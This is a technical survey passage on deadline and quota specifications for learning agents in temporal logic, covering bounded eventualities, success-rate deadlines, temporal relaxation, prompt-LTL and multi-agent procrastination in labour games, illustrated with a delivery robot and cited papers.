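Suppose the addressee is eight steps from the dock and the deadline is five steps. Every policy then satisfies F≤5 delivered with probability zero. Under a pass/fail reward, going and waiting are both worth 0, so the reward doesn't favor moving. A learning agent also gets 0 in every practice run, so it can't learn to deliver from practice.

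A count can fail in the same way. If the robot carries one parcel at a time, its earliest possible deliveries are at steps 8, 24, 40, 56, 72 and 88. It can make six deliveries by step 100 but not seven, so a quota of seven gives it no reason to make even one. If trips are penalized, the robot may also ignore a quota that it could meet.

At the other extreme, F≤10,000 delivered lets the robot stay at its dock for 9,992 steps and still succeed. A quota of one parcel by step 100 lets it stop working at step 8.

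In this building, the designer can count the steps and set the deadline at eight or a little more. When success depends on chance, the designer also has to decide how often the robot may fail.

### Calculating a deadline from a success rate

Suppose the robot is waiting with a parcel outside a locked office. At each step, starting with step 1, someone opens the door with probability 0.2, and the robot delivers at once. The door stays shut for k steps with probability 0.8^k, so the robot succeeds by step k with probability

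1 − 0.8^k.

This comes to 0.89 by step 10, 0.96 by step 14 and 0.99 by step 20. If the designer wants a success rate of at least 95%, the shortest possible deadline is 14 steps, because the probability at step 13 is still just under 0.95. For a target rate p, the deadline has to satisfy

k ≥ log(1 − p) / log(0.8).

A target of 99.9% needs 31 steps, and 99.9999% needs 62. *Parametric LTL on Markov Chains* (Chakraborty and Katoen, 2014) uses a similar example to show that the required deadline grows without limit as the target approaches 100%. No deadline can meet a target of exactly 100%, because the door, like the trolley in the corridor, can block the robot for any number of steps.

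Lower targets can be out of reach too. If the robot also has a 0.02 chance of breaking down for good at each step, it delivers in at most 91% of runs (0.2/0.22), however late the deadline is. The designer then has to accept a lower target or build a more reliable robot.

For a larger building, the designer can calculate the success rate for a trial deadline, double the deadline until the rate reaches the target, and then search between the last two values. Chakraborty and Katoen give a formula for the longest deadline this search has to try, but it is not reliable. For the locked office, it requires taking the logarithm of a negative number.

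When the robot has a choice of actions, the shortest deadline also depends on its policy. In the earlier example, where the stairs work 70% of the time and the ramp is slower but certain, the shortest deadline is two steps for a 70% target and eight for a 95% target. Ummels and Baier (2013), in *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models*, call problems of this type "quantile queries". They look for the smallest budget that lets an agent reach its goal with at least a given probability, and the budget can be battery charge as well as time. Their algorithm for MDPs can take exponential time, but they have a faster one for models in which the agent makes no choices.

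All these calculations need accurate probabilities. If the office door really opens with probability 0.1 instead of 0.2, the 14-step deadline gives a success rate of only 77%, and a 95% target needs 29 steps.

The designer can choose a count in the same way. Suppose the robot stands in a busy hall with plenty of parcels and hands one over at each step with probability 0.2. It averages 20 deliveries in 100 steps, but it would meet a quota of 20 only 54% of the time. The largest quota it would meet at least 95% of the time is 14.

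### One deadline for many requests

Suppose the robot receives 100 requests, one after another, each for a locked office of this kind. The specification is bounded response with the 14-step deadline, G(request → F≤14 delivered). The robot meets each deadline with probability 0.956, so it meets all 100 with probability 0.956^100, or about 0.01. On average it misses between four and five. If the requests never stop, the probability that it meets every deadline is 0.

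For any fixed number of requests, a longer deadline raises the robot's chance of never being late. The table gives the shortest deadline that makes this chance at least 95%.

| Number of requests | Shortest deadline |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14 steps |
| 100 | 34 steps |
| 10,000 | 55 steps |
| 1,000,000 | 76 steps |

Multiplying the number of requests by 100 adds only about 20 steps to the deadline, but no deadline is long enough for an endless run. Chakraborty and Katoen prove a general result of this kind about "always within k steps" for a system that has settled into a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. If there is a longest possible gap between deliveries, the system always meets a deadline of at least that length with probability 1, and a shorter one with probability 0. If gaps can be of any length, the probability is 0 for every deadline. Because the probability is always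 0 or 1, no choice of k gives such a system a success rate of 95%.

A designer who wants "always within k" when chance is involved must therefore add to the formula. One option is a finite horizon, such as a delivery within 34 steps for each of the first 100 requests. Another is a required success rate for each individual request, such as a 95% chance of a delivery within 14 steps. The robot meets the second requirement forever, even though it is certain to be late sometimes.

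The designer can also allow a set number of misses. The robot has a probability above 0.99 of answering at least 90 of 100 requests within 14 steps. But the designer must not require this for every 100 consecutive requests on an endless run, because the robot will eventually miss more than ten in some stretch of 100.

### The burden on the designer

Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, object to languages that make time bounds compulsory, such as signal temporal logic (STL), where every temporal operator needs one. Their example is a robot that has to open a fridge, put a beer on a shelf and close the door. In STL, the designer has to specify how long each action may take. If the designer allows five seconds for the door and the motor needs eight, the robot fails at a task it can do. Li and colleagues say that designers often care whether the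 robot finishes but have no strict requirement about when.

"Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Rewards" introduces a language called truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL), in which time bounds are optional. Each formula has a robustness score, as in STL, which the robot uses as its reward. In the paper's first experiment, a simulated arm has to avoid two obstacles and satisfy "eventually always at the goal".

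However, each run in this experiment lasts 200 steps. On a finite run, "eventually always at the goal" is true exactly when the arm is at the goal at the last step. The designers therefore set a deadline of 200 steps when they chose the run length. The goal part of the score depends only on the arm's distance from the goal at the last step, so arriving early earns nothing extra. A second task, in which the arm has to reach several goals in order, uses runs of 500 steps.

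The objection is much stronger against a separate deadline for every stage than against one deadline for the whole task. Suppose a task has three stages and the robot completes its current stage with probability 0.2 at each step. With a single deadline, 30 steps are enough for a 95% chance of finishing. If each stage has its own deadline, counted from the end of the previous stage, the designer has to allow 19 steps per stage, or 57 in total, for the same chance, because steps left over when one stage finishes early can't be used for a later stage.

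Stage deadlines can still be useful because they let a monitor report a robot stuck at the fridge door before the whole task runs out of time. Some stages also have real time limits, such as how long the fridge may stay open. But where a stage has no such limit, an invented one only adds a way to fail. In TLTL, the designer can add explicit bounds where they help.

### Deadlines that can stretch

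In temporal relaxation, the designer writes a deadline that can move. The formula F≤10 delivered becomes F≤10+τ delivered, where τ is an adjustable number of steps. A delivery at step 12 satisfies the formula when τ = 2, and a delivery at step 7 satisfies it even when τ = −3.

A single automaton can represent all these versions. The countdown for F≤10 delivered needs 13 states, but the relaxed automaton needs only two, Waiting and Done. The step at which it reaches Done determines the smallest τ that would have been enough. Aksaray and colleagues illustrate this with the task "visit A for two consecutive steps between times 1 and 3", relaxing the 3 to 3 + τ. If the robot leaves A after one step, the relaxed automaton returns to an earlier state and the robot can try again.

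If τ can be any size, the relaxed formula is equivalent to F delivered, and the robot can again postpone delivery forever. Aksaray and colleagues prevent this by fixing the total time. Their delivery drone has 20 steps for each of its three stages, or 62 steps including the moves between stages. The drone may be late for one stage if it makes up the time in another, but it has to finish by step 62. The success rates in their paper are for this relaxed task, so a successful run may have missed one of the original windows.

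To decide when the drone can spare time for monitoring, the algorithm needs an upper limit on how often a move goes wrong. The true rate was 0.1. The table shows what happened when the designers assumed higher values, with a required success rate of 70%.

| Assumed chance of a bad move | Runs that completed the task | Average monitoring reward late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 83.9% | 193.9 |
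| 0.15 | 95.5% | 155.5 |
| 0.20 | 99.0% | 130.6 |

A cautious assumption made the drone more reliable than the designers required, but worse at its other work. With the correct value of 0.1 and a required rate of only 50%, the drone completed the task in 54.1% of runs and earned 205.8.

Longer windows were a better way to gain reward because they did not lower the completion rate. With an assumed value of 0.15, Aksaray and colleagues compared windows of 20, 30 and 40 steps. The drone completed the task in 95%, 97% and 97% of runs, while its average reward rose from 155 to 362 and then 582. Part of this increase came from longer runs, but the reward per step also almost doubled, from 2.5 to 4.8. The looser deadlines did not make the drone idle because it had something useful to do with the spare time.

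Lin and colleagues also let stages run late within a fixed total, but they adjust the drone's caution from experience. Their agent, which switches between a task policy and a reward-collecting policy from run to run, keeps a record of how often the task policy has succeeded. From this it calculates a cautious estimate of that policy's success rate, the lower end of a 99% confidence interval. It then uses the task policy with probability

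required rate / cautious estimate,

or always, if this ratio is above 1.

Suppose the required rate is 70% and the task policy has succeeded in 95 of 100 runs. The cautious estimate of its success rate is 0.86, so the agent uses the task policy in 81% of runs and can ignore the task in the rest. After 950 successes in 1,000 runs, the estimate rises to 0.93 and the agent needs the task policy in only 75% of runs. In Lin and colleagues' simulations, the success rate stayed close to the required rate, while the earlier algorithm exceeded it and collected less reward. The guarantee holds only if the task policy can reach the required rate within the total time, and then only with high confidence, because the agent estimates the policy's success rate from samples.

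The designer can check this condition in advance, but some methods of calculation give much weaker guarantees than others. For one two-stage task with 17 steps, a quick formula gave a guaranteed success rate of only 0.36 from the base. A slower, step-by-step calculation through the model gave 0.80 from the same information. A designer who relied on the quick formula might choose a much longer deadline than the task needs.

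Relaxation can also repair a specification that is impossible to satisfy as written. Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2022), in *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis*, look for the smallest changes to a task's time windows that make it possible. Their simulated robot has to visit region A between steps 32 and 42, stay in region C from step 47 to 67, and visit region B between steps 77 and 87. It cannot do all three on time. The method starts the window for A four steps earlier, starts the stay in C six steps later, and ends the window for B two steps later.

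The method measures each change as a fraction of the largest change the designer allows, which in this test was the length of the window. The fractions are 4/11, 6/21 and 2/11, and their average, which the method minimises, is 0.28. Without this limit, a robot could satisfy "between steps 5 and 10" at step 100. With a limit equal to the window's length, a ten-step deadline can extend to at most 20 steps, with a penalty for lateness.

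If a stage would need more than the maximum change, the method drops it. In another test, the robot could not reach its first region in time. Dropping that stage let the robot complete the other two on schedule. A method that tried to limit the worst delay missed all three. But the average gives every stage the same weight. For a robot that has to collect a parcel and deliver it, dropping the delivery would count as no worse than dropping the collection, so the designer has to mark some stages as essential. The method also needs a model of how the robot moves.

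### Taking the deadline from trial runs

A designer who doesn't know the probabilities can instead let the robot complete the task 59 times and use the longest time as the deadline. If the runs are independent and conditions stay the same, there is at least a 95% chance that this deadline covers at least 95% of future runs. It would cover fewer only if all 59 times fell within the fastest 95% of runs, which has a probability of 0.95^59, or just under 0.05.

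This method needs no model, but it tends to give a longer deadline than necessary. For the locked office, the longest of 59 waits is typically about 20 steps, while the calculation from the true probability gives 14. With more trial runs, the designer can use a value below the maximum.

The designer also has to choose whose times to record. The robot may be slower than a person demonstrating the task. A robot that already has a loose deadline may have spent most of it at the dock, so its times would depend more on the old deadline than on the task. Trial runs should therefore come from a robot that is rewarded more for finishing sooner, for example through a discounted reward. A language-model agent could also forecast its own runtime, but the designer would need to check the forecast against recorded runs.

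### Requiring a bound without naming it

The designer can also leave the bound unspecified by using F_p, the "prompt" version of "eventually" that Kupferman and colleagues propose. A system satisfies F_p delivered if there is a single number k such that every run contains a delivery within k steps.

A system can satisfy "eventually" without satisfying the prompt version when somebody else controls the timing. A robot at a reception desk illustrates one of Kupferman and colleagues' formulas. The robot must stay at the desk while a visitor is there, step away the moment the visitor first leaves, and eventually stay at the desk for good. It can do this by leaving for one time step and then returning permanently. But the visitor may stay for a thousand steps or a million, so no fixed k limits the time until the robot's final return.

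Robots that share a lift can have the same problem if the lift's controller guarantees only that each robot gets infinitely many rides. Jacobs and colleagues therefore replace this guarantee with bounded fairness, under which every process gets a turn within some fixed number of steps.

A system that meets the prompt requirement still meets it when the length of a step changes, as with plain "eventually". Jacobs, Sakr and Zimmermann (2019) prove this for formulas that don't use "at the next step" in *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems*. If a change makes each stretch of identical labels at most d times as long, a system that met the requirement with bound k still meets it with bound d × k.

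To check a prompt requirement without trying every possible k, Kupferman and colleagues use an alternating-colour method:

1. Colour every step of the trace red or green, so that the trace splits into blocks of a single colour and the colour keeps changing forever.
2. Replace "promptly delivered" with "delivered in this block, in the next block or at the step just after that".
3. Check the resulting formula, which is ordinary LTL with one extra label for the colour.

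If no block is longer than k steps, this formula limits every wait to 2k steps. In the other direction, if every wait is at most k steps, any colouring with blocks of at least k steps satisfies the formula.

The formula alone does not stop the blocks from growing without limit. When the method is used to build a controller, the controller also chooses the colours, and its finite memory limits the length of each block. If a controller with n internal states stayed on one colour for more than n + 1 steps, it would repeat a state within that block. It could then repeat the same loop forever without changing colour, which the formula forbids. Every wait is therefore at most 2n + 2 steps.

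When the system already exists, the method searches for a run that violates the formula and repeats a state within every block. Each repeated state forms a loop, and the system can make the wait longer than any proposed bound by going round these loops more times. In the worst case, both tasks are about as hard as for ordinary LTL.

The smallest bound that works can be enormous. Kupferman and colleagues describe a formula that makes a system count in binary and requires it to reach the highest number promptly. The formula's length grows only in proportion to the number of bits, but with 30 bits, counting alone takes more than a billion steps.

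For a system that already exists, finding the best bound takes no more than polynomial memory. Finding the best bound is harder when a program must also build the controller. Tentrup, Weinert and Zimmermann (2015), in *Approximating Optimal Bounds in Prompt-LTL Realizability in Doubly-exponential Time*, report that the best exact algorithms take triply exponential time. Their algorithm is exponentially faster but may return a bound up to twice as large as the best one. It uses the colour method with blocks of at most 1 step, then 2, then 3, until it finds a controller that works. If it first finds one with blocks of at most k steps, the best bound lies between k and 2k, and the algorithm returns 2k.

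Their experiments also show that a tighter bound can require a controller with more internal states. In one test, a controller shares out six resources, can grant only one at a time, and has to answer requests for two of them promptly. For the robot, these would be six offices, two of them with priority. A controller with six states can guarantee the priority offices a wait of at most 6 steps, one with eight states can guarantee 4, and one with twelve can guarantee 2. The six-state controller simply visits each office in turn. To guarantee 2 steps, the robot can visit both priority offices and then one of the other four, rotating through those four. Each of the four then gets a visit only every 12 steps instead of every 6.

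The main weakness of the prompt requirement is that it accepts any bound, however large. Jacobs and colleagues note that a system that satisfies it with one bound also satisfies it with every larger bound. A robot that waits at its dock for a billion steps before delivering therefore meets the requirement, although at one step per second the parcel arrives after almost 32 years. As with plain "eventually", it is impossible to prove a violation from a finite log.

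The requirement is also too strict when chance is involved. The robot at the locked office delivers within 20 steps 99% of the time, but it fails the requirement because no k covers every run. The prompt requirement is therefore more useful for checking a design than for instructing a learning agent. If the designer can show from a model of the system that a bound exists, they can calculate a good value for k and write it into F≤k.

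## When the best policy is the bare minimum at the last moment

A robot that must make five deliveries by step 20 can't postpone forever, but it may make exactly five and leave them until steps 16 to 20. If each delivery carries a penalty, the robot has a reason to stop at five. It needs a further reason to be late, such as a reward that arrives only at the deadline or a chance that somebody else will do the work.

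### Five deliveries by step 20

Suppose the robot is in a hall with plenty of parcels. At each of steps 1 to 20, it can deliver one parcel or wait. It receives a reward of 1 if it has made at least five deliveries by step 20, and it loses 0.05 for each delivery. Every delivery succeeds, and rewards are not discounted.

Five deliveries earn 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.75. A sixth lowers this to 0.70, and stopping at four earns −0.20, so five is the best number. The robot earns the same 0.75 whether it delivers at steps 1 to 5, at steps 16 to 20, or in any of the other 15,502 ways to choose five steps out of 20.

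When an optimal robot finishes therefore depends on how it breaks ties. A robot that picks one of these schedules at random makes its last delivery at step 20 in a quarter of runs. If it instead tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to deliver, until it has made five deliveries or has no steps to spare, it finishes around step 10 on average, and at step 20 in only 1% of runs. A robot that always favours waiting is equally optimal, but it finishes at step 20 every time.

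Without the delivery cost, even the number of deliveries can vary among the best policies. The robot can combine waiting and delivering in 1,048,576 ways over 20 steps, and the 1,042,380 that include at least five deliveries all earn 1.

Discounting breaks the tie between acting early and acting late, but which one it favors depends on when the reward arrives. The table gives the robot's payoff with a discount factor of 0.95 per step.

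| When the reward of 1 arrives | Deliveries at steps 1–5 | Deliveries at steps 16–20 |
|---|---|---|
| At step 20 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| At the fifth delivery | 0.56 | 0.26 |

If the reward arrives at step 20, it is worth 0.36 under every successful schedule. Only the penalties for working vary, and later penalties count for less, so the robot works as late as it can. If the reward arrives at the fifth delivery, finishing at step 5 raises its value to 0.77, which more than makes up for the earlier penalties. With discounting, rewarding the robot when the automaton reaches Done leads to the opposite schedule from rewarding it when the run ends, even though a designer may see little difference between the two choices.

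Chebolu and Dayan (2024), in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, found the same contrast in a simulation. Their agent has a 16-week semester to complete at least 14 units of work. When the reward comes at the end of the semester, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 per week leaves the work until the end. It no longer delays when it gets the reward on completing the fourteenth unit.

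A deadline can also favour late action because consequences after the deadline don't count. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to travel as far as possible in a limited time. The version that was told how much time was left learned to throw itself forward at the end. The fall would have stopped an ongoing run, but it didn't matter because the run was over.

### Attempts that can fail

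Now suppose each delivery attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 and incurs a penalty of 0.05 whether or not it succeeds. There is again no discounting. The robot stops when it has made five deliveries or no longer has enough time to reach five.

| Steps left when the robot starts | Chance of success | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 20 | Almost 1 | 0.69 |

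The robot now does best by starting at once. But it gains less than 0.01 by starting with 20 steps left instead of 10, so even a small benefit from waiting can change the best policy. For example, with a reward at step 20 and a discount factor of 0.95, the robot does best by starting at step 12. If every attempt worked, it would start at step 16.

Risk leads the robot to leave itself more time, but it still stops at the minimum of five deliveries if it can see which attempts have worked. If it can't, it must fix the number of attempts in advance. The best number is then eight, which produces 6.4 deliveries on average.

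An unreliable agent can succeed more often than a reliable one. Ignore the delivery cost, and suppose each step of delay in starting is worth 0.08 to the robot. If 1.5% of its attempts fail, starting with six steps left instead of five would raise its chance of success by only 0.07, so it starts at the last moment and succeeds 93% of the time. If 20% of its attempts fail, starting with eight steps left instead of seven raises its chance by 0.09, so it starts with eight left and succeeds 94% of the time. In *Deadlines and distractions*, Saez-Marti and Sjögren (2008) prove a similar result for workers. Those who expect frequent distractions start earlier as a precaution, and may outperform those who are distracted less.

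### Labour games

In *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith (2025) study tasks of this kind for groups of agents. In their "labour games", a group has T steps to complete U units of work. At each step, all agents simultaneously choose to do one unit or idle. Each unit an agent does lowers its payoff by r. If the group has done fewer than U units when time runs out, each agent's payoff drops by a failure penalty f. Both amounts can differ between agents. The agents can see what the others have done but can't otherwise communicate. Each agent's f is larger than its r, and T is larger than U, so a single agent has time to do everything.

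An agent's labour capacity is f/r, the number of units at which doing the work is as bad as failing. For the delivery robot, the penalty f is the lost reward of 1, so its capacity is 1/0.05 = 20 units.

An agent acting alone completes the task if its capacity is at least U. Otherwise it idles from the start, because partial work has a cost and doesn't prevent the penalty. If each delivery cost 0.25, the robot's capacity would be 4. It would meet a quota of four but deliver nothing if the designer raised the quota to five.

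The central theorem concerns critical completion, which means that the last unit of work happens at the last possible step. It applies to an agent whose capacity is at least U and that doesn't know what the other agents want. The argument runs as follows:

1. Each unit that somebody else does is one unit fewer for this agent.
2. Idling costs nothing as long as there are more steps left than units.
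3. The agent therefore idles until the two numbers are equal, and then works at every step.
4. If somebody else does a unit in the meantime, the agent has a step to spare and idles again.

With U = 5 and T = 20, the robot idles for 15 steps and delivers at steps 16 to 20. If a colleague has made two of the deliveries by step 8, the robot starts at step 18 instead. With T = 20,000, it idles for 19,995 steps. The last delivery always happens at the last step, unless others finish the whole job earlier.

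### The chance of help

The argument depends on the possibility that somebody else will do some of the work. Schiavone and colleagues say that all steps are equally good for an agent on its own, as in the delivery example. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a deadline and a cost are enough to make an agent act late.

Even a very small chance of help is enough to make the robot wait if its own deliveries always succeed, because it then loses nothing by waiting. Suppose a colleague makes one of the robot's deliveries with probability 0.02 at each step. If the robot idles for 15 steps, it can expect the colleague to make 0.3 deliveries, which saves it 0.015.

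When the robot's attempts can fail, it has to weigh this saving against the risk. With a success rate of 0.8, idling until ten steps are left saves about 0.013, while the added risk lowers the expected payoff by about 0.006. Idling for three more steps saves another 0.004 but lowers the expected payoff by a further 0.12. The robot therefore postpones the work but starts well before the last moment.

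The help can also come from the weather rather than another agent. *Joint Scheduling of Deferrable and Nondeferrable Demand with Colocated Stochastic Supply* (Jeon, Tong and Zhao, 2025) considers a household that has to charge an electric car by a deadline, using power from the grid or from its own solar panels, whose output varies unpredictably. The best policy, which the paper calls the "Principle of Procrastination", is to put off buying grid power because the sun may come out later and make it unnecessary. For example, if the price is constant and the car needs 20 kilowatt-hours and can take 5 per hour, the household can wait until four hours before the deadline to start buying.

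Jeon and colleagues also describe an algorithm that learns the best thresholds for buying when the household doesn't know the probabilities. It did better than standard methods on real-world data. This supports the theory that delaying is beneficial in this setting, but it doesn't show that a learning agent would learn to procrastinate on its own, because the designers built procrastination into the algorithm's structure.

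### Agents that could each finish alone

When several agents have enough capacity, an agent's first unit of work signals to the others that more will follow, because no agent would start unless it was willing to finish. Schiavone and colleagues call such an agent "committed".

Suppose two robots, each with a capacity of 20, share the quota of five deliveries. Neither moves until step 16, the last moment at which one of them could still do everything alone. Both deliver at that step, which leaves three parcels. They now count on each other and together need only two more steps, so they idle until step 19. Both deliver again, which leaves one parcel for step 20 that each robot would prefer the other to deliver.

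According to the theory, agents with a capacity below U never contribute. Suppose each delivery costs 0.25, so both robots have a capacity of 4. They could split the work, with one making three deliveries at a cost of 0.75 and the other two at a cost of 0.50. Both would do better than if they failed, which costs 1. But each waits for a sign that the other is committed, so neither starts and both incur the penalty.

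Other outcomes are also rational. If each robot expects the other to do its share of the three-two split, neither can gain by doing less. Early completion can be stable too. Suppose one robot with a capacity of 20 always makes all five deliveries at steps 1 to 5, and the other never works. The first gains nothing by waiting, because no help will come, and the second has no reason to change. The theory's prediction of late work depends on the assumption that agents hope for help but rely only on agents that have already started.

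Schiavone and colleagues instead examine "optimistic" agents, which assume that enough others will join in. A group of these agents can complete tasks that no member would do alone, and a discount on the first unit of work has a similar effect. The agents still tend to finish at the last step.

### Four learning agents

Schiavone and colleagues tested the theory with four agents that learned separately using proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning method. Two agents had a capacity of 12, one had 6 and one had 2. The task required 10 to 12 units of work, and the time limit was two to four steps longer than the number of units. The researchers used no discounting and averaged the results over four training runs of about 10,000 games each.

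The agents soon learned to finish at or near the last step, and they rarely failed. Each of the two agents with a capacity of 12 did about half of the work, while the other two averaged less than one unit per game. These results agree with the theory.

The two capable agents could have finished together with seven to ten steps to spare, which shows that they learned to delay. The time limits were short enough to force a late finish only for an agent working alone.

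The reason for the delay is less clear. The theory predicts that a single agent would have no preference about timing, but the experiment did not test one. If a single agent also finished late, the chance of help from others could not fully explain the delay. Agents might instead delay because the cost of work is immediate while the penalty comes only at the end of the game, which may make the cost easier to learn about. The experiment also used time limits of at most 16 steps, whereas the theorem covers limits of any length.

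In another version, where the agents could see each other's costs, the two less capable agents did more of the work, but the group failed more often. Schiavone and colleagues suggest that full information turned the task into a game of chicken, in which each agent holds out, hoping another will give way. Agents that hold out until the last few steps have no time to recover if nobody does.

### Taking the deadline away

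Schiavone and colleagues claim that several agents with a burdensome task and no hard deadline will procrastinate forever. This is correct for the rewards in a labour game, because the penalty comes only when time runs out, which never happens without a time limit. A single agent would also idle forever, like the robot that stays at its dock to save its battery, so the result doesn't depend on other agents.

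The claim doesn't hold for every task without a deadline. Suppose two robots need only one delivery between them. Both earn 1 as soon as either delivers, with a discount factor of 0.95, and whoever delivers loses 0.05. Each would prefer that the other deliver, but waiting reduces the reward. If both follow the same policy, then in equilibrium each tries to deliver with probability 0.49 at every step. The chance that at least one delivers at any step is then 74%, so the delivery is sometimes a little late but almost never takes long.

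*Collaborating* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2011) uses a richer model, in which team members work on a project of uncertain length and can't see each other's effort. They do less work than they should and put it off, and their effort dwindles over time but never stops while the project is unfinished. Larger teams take longer to succeed, and deadlines help.

Deadlines can create a different problem when agents can't see each other's results. *Delay and deadlines* (Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn, 2014) studies partners who each know privately whether their own efforts have succeeded. Those who haven't succeeded leave the work to others when the deadline is far away, and those who have succeeded hide it when the deadline is close, so that their partners go on working. This can't happen in a labour game, because every agent can see how much work is left.

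### Changing the assumptions

The theorem on critical completion assumes that all units of work are the same, that there is no discounting and that work never fails.

The last assumption matters most. An agent that starts with exactly as many steps left as units required will miss the minimum if a single step fails, so on a long task even a slight risk of failure at each step gives it a strong reason to start earlier.

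Discounting strengthens the result if the penalty still arrives at the deadline, because even an agent on its own then prefers to work later. Schiavone and colleagues describe rewarding completion as equivalent to penalising failure, but with discounting this is true only if the reward also arrives at the deadline. A reward that arrives on completion can make the agent work early.

If units differ, an agent may have a reason to start early even without discounting. For example, if some parcels are light and others are heavy, a robot that expects a colleague to help can take the light ones first and leave the heavy ones. Units can also differ in ways the agent discovers only by starting. If one parcel in ten takes four steps instead of one, a robot that starts five deliveries with five steps left will be late 41% of the time.

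A labour game also limits each agent to one unit per step. In Zhang and Ma's *Procrastination in Rational Agents* (2019), an agent decides how much to do each day, so its schedule depends on how the cost grows with the amount done. Suppose that delivering *a* parcels in one step costs the robot 0.05 × √*a*. Five deliveries then cost 0.11 in a single step, compared with 0.25 at one per step, so the robot makes them all at once. In Zhang and Ma's model, an agent with this kind of cost does everything on the last day if the reward comes after the deadline, and on the first day if progress earns an immediate reward.

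Now suppose that the penalty is 0.05 × *a*², which penalizes hurrying. Making five deliveries in one step incurs a penalty of 1.25, so the robot spreads them out. If it reaches step 20 without having made any, the penalty exceeds the reward, and its best choice is to give up. Zhang and Ma similarly find that an agent that gets little reward for unfinished work does best not to start if it has too little time.

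### Students with a quota

People given a minimum count and a deadline often do exactly the minimum, but not usually at the last moment. In *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world*, Zhang and Ma (2024) followed 194 psychology students who had to take part in at least seven hours of research during a semester. Of these, 93 stopped at the minimum, 80 did more and 21 did less. Extra credit for additional hours may explain why so many did more.

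The 93 students who stopped at the minimum finished on day 77.5 on average, about a month before the deadline on day 109. Those who discounted future rewards more steeply tended to work later. The correlation was 0.28, so discounting accounted for about 8% of the variation in when they worked.

Chebolu and Dayan used data from the same course to look for other explanations. In one of their simulations, the agent discounts future effort more steeply than future rewards, so work always looks easier if it comes later. In week 0, its best plan is to start in week 2, but when week 2 arrives, its best plan is to start in week 4. It keeps revising the plan until the deadline forces it to work. In another simulation, the agent doesn't discount but waits for an interesting study to come up.

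Several of these simulations produce similar patterns of work, and each resembles what some of the students did. So a designer who sees an agent finish at the last moment can't tell from the timing alone whether it discounts its costs, hopes for help or is waiting for something better.

### Whether the agent knows the deadline

An agent can aim for the last moment only if it knows when that is, so a designer might try to prevent late work by hiding the deadline. *The value of information on deadlines* (Serena, 2018) examines when this helps. In its model, an agent has one or two periods to complete a task, and working in a period raises its chance of success but takes effort.

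Suppose the first period of work helps more than the second. An agent that knows it has only one period will work even for a fairly small reward. An agent that knows it has two needs a larger reward to work as hard, because it can make up for a lazy first period later. An agent that doesn't know how many periods it has needs a reward somewhere in between. So with a fairly small reward, telling the agent its deadline raises the average chance of success, because it gets the agent to work when time is short. With a larger reward, hiding the deadline raises that chance more, because an agent with two periods works in the first in case there is no second.

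Serena reaches the same conclusion when the second period of work helps more than the first, though for different reasons. The case for hiding the deadline disappears if the agent is a strong procrastinator, one that greatly underestimates how burdensome the work will seem in the next period.

Hiding the deadline can also bring back indefinite postponement. Suppose the robot earns a net reward of 0.95 for a delivery, which ends its shift, and 0.02 for other work at each step before that. The deadline arrives at each step with probability 0.01. By waiting one step, the robot gains 0.02 and loses about 0.01 in expected reward, so it waits. If the deadline hasn't arrived by the next step, the robot faces the same choice and waits again. It never delivers, so it is certain to miss the deadline eventually.

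*An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices* (2025) describes this pattern in a model of human decisions. If the chance that time runs out stays constant, an agent that once prefers to postpone will always prefer to. If the agent knows the deadline, the pressure to act grows as the date approaches. If the robot knew the deadline was step 100, it would do its other work for 99 steps and then deliver.

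## Rewarding earliness and surplus

With a pass/fail reward for F≤20 delivered, a delivery at step 8 earns the same reward as one at step 20. A designer who prefers early deliveries, or more deliveries than the minimum, can build that preference into the reward. This weakens the incentive to do the minimum at the last moment, but it can also make the robot take risks, rush or stay too long.

### How far a delivery could slip

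Time robustness measures how far the events in a trace can shift before the trace stops satisfying the specification. Left time robustness is the largest tolerable shift to an earlier time, and right time robustness is the largest tolerable shift to a later time. If a trace satisfies F≤k delivered with a single delivery at step t, then

left = t and right = k − t.

For a delivery at step 14 with a deadline of step 20, left time robustness is 14 and right time robustness is 6. A robot that maximises right time robustness delivers as early as it can, while one that maximises left time robustness delivers at step 20.

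Ordinary (spatial) robustness does not reward earliness. Suppose the robot has to come within half a metre of a desk in the first 20 steps. Its score at each step is 0.5 minus its distance from the desk in metres, and "eventually" takes the highest score in the window, by the definition in Buyukkocak and Aksaray. A robot that is 0.1 metres away at step 20 scores 0.4, while one that gets to 0.3 metres away at step 5 and stays there scores 0.2.

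### Controllers that maximise time robustness

*Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2021) calculates time robustness from the individual conditions in a formula. The count for each condition at each step is how long the condition keeps its current value, looking either forward or back in time. "Eventually" takes the highest count in its window, and "and" takes the lowest count among its parts.

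Under this definition, a delivery that registers for only one step has a time robustness of zero, no matter when it happens, so the designer needs a lasting condition, such as "the parcel is on the desk". If the parcel arrives at step 14 and stays on the desk, the right value is again 6, because by step 20 the condition has held for six more steps. The left value now depends on where the record ends.

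To find the best plan, the paper uses a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers:

1. A variable for each condition and step is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not.
2. Counters run backwards from the end of the plan and measure each unbroken stretch of 1s or 0s.
3. Further constraints combine these counts according to the formula.
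4. The solver picks the control inputs that give the highest score, using a linear model of how the system moves.

In one case study, a drone must stay at a height of at least 20 from step 20 to step 30, and at or below 10 from step 60 to step 70. The best plan still works if the drone starts up to 23 steps early, because it keeps the drone high until step 53, 23 steps longer than the task requires. In another case study, two robots share surveillance of an area and recharge between visits, and the best plan still works if they start 14 steps early.

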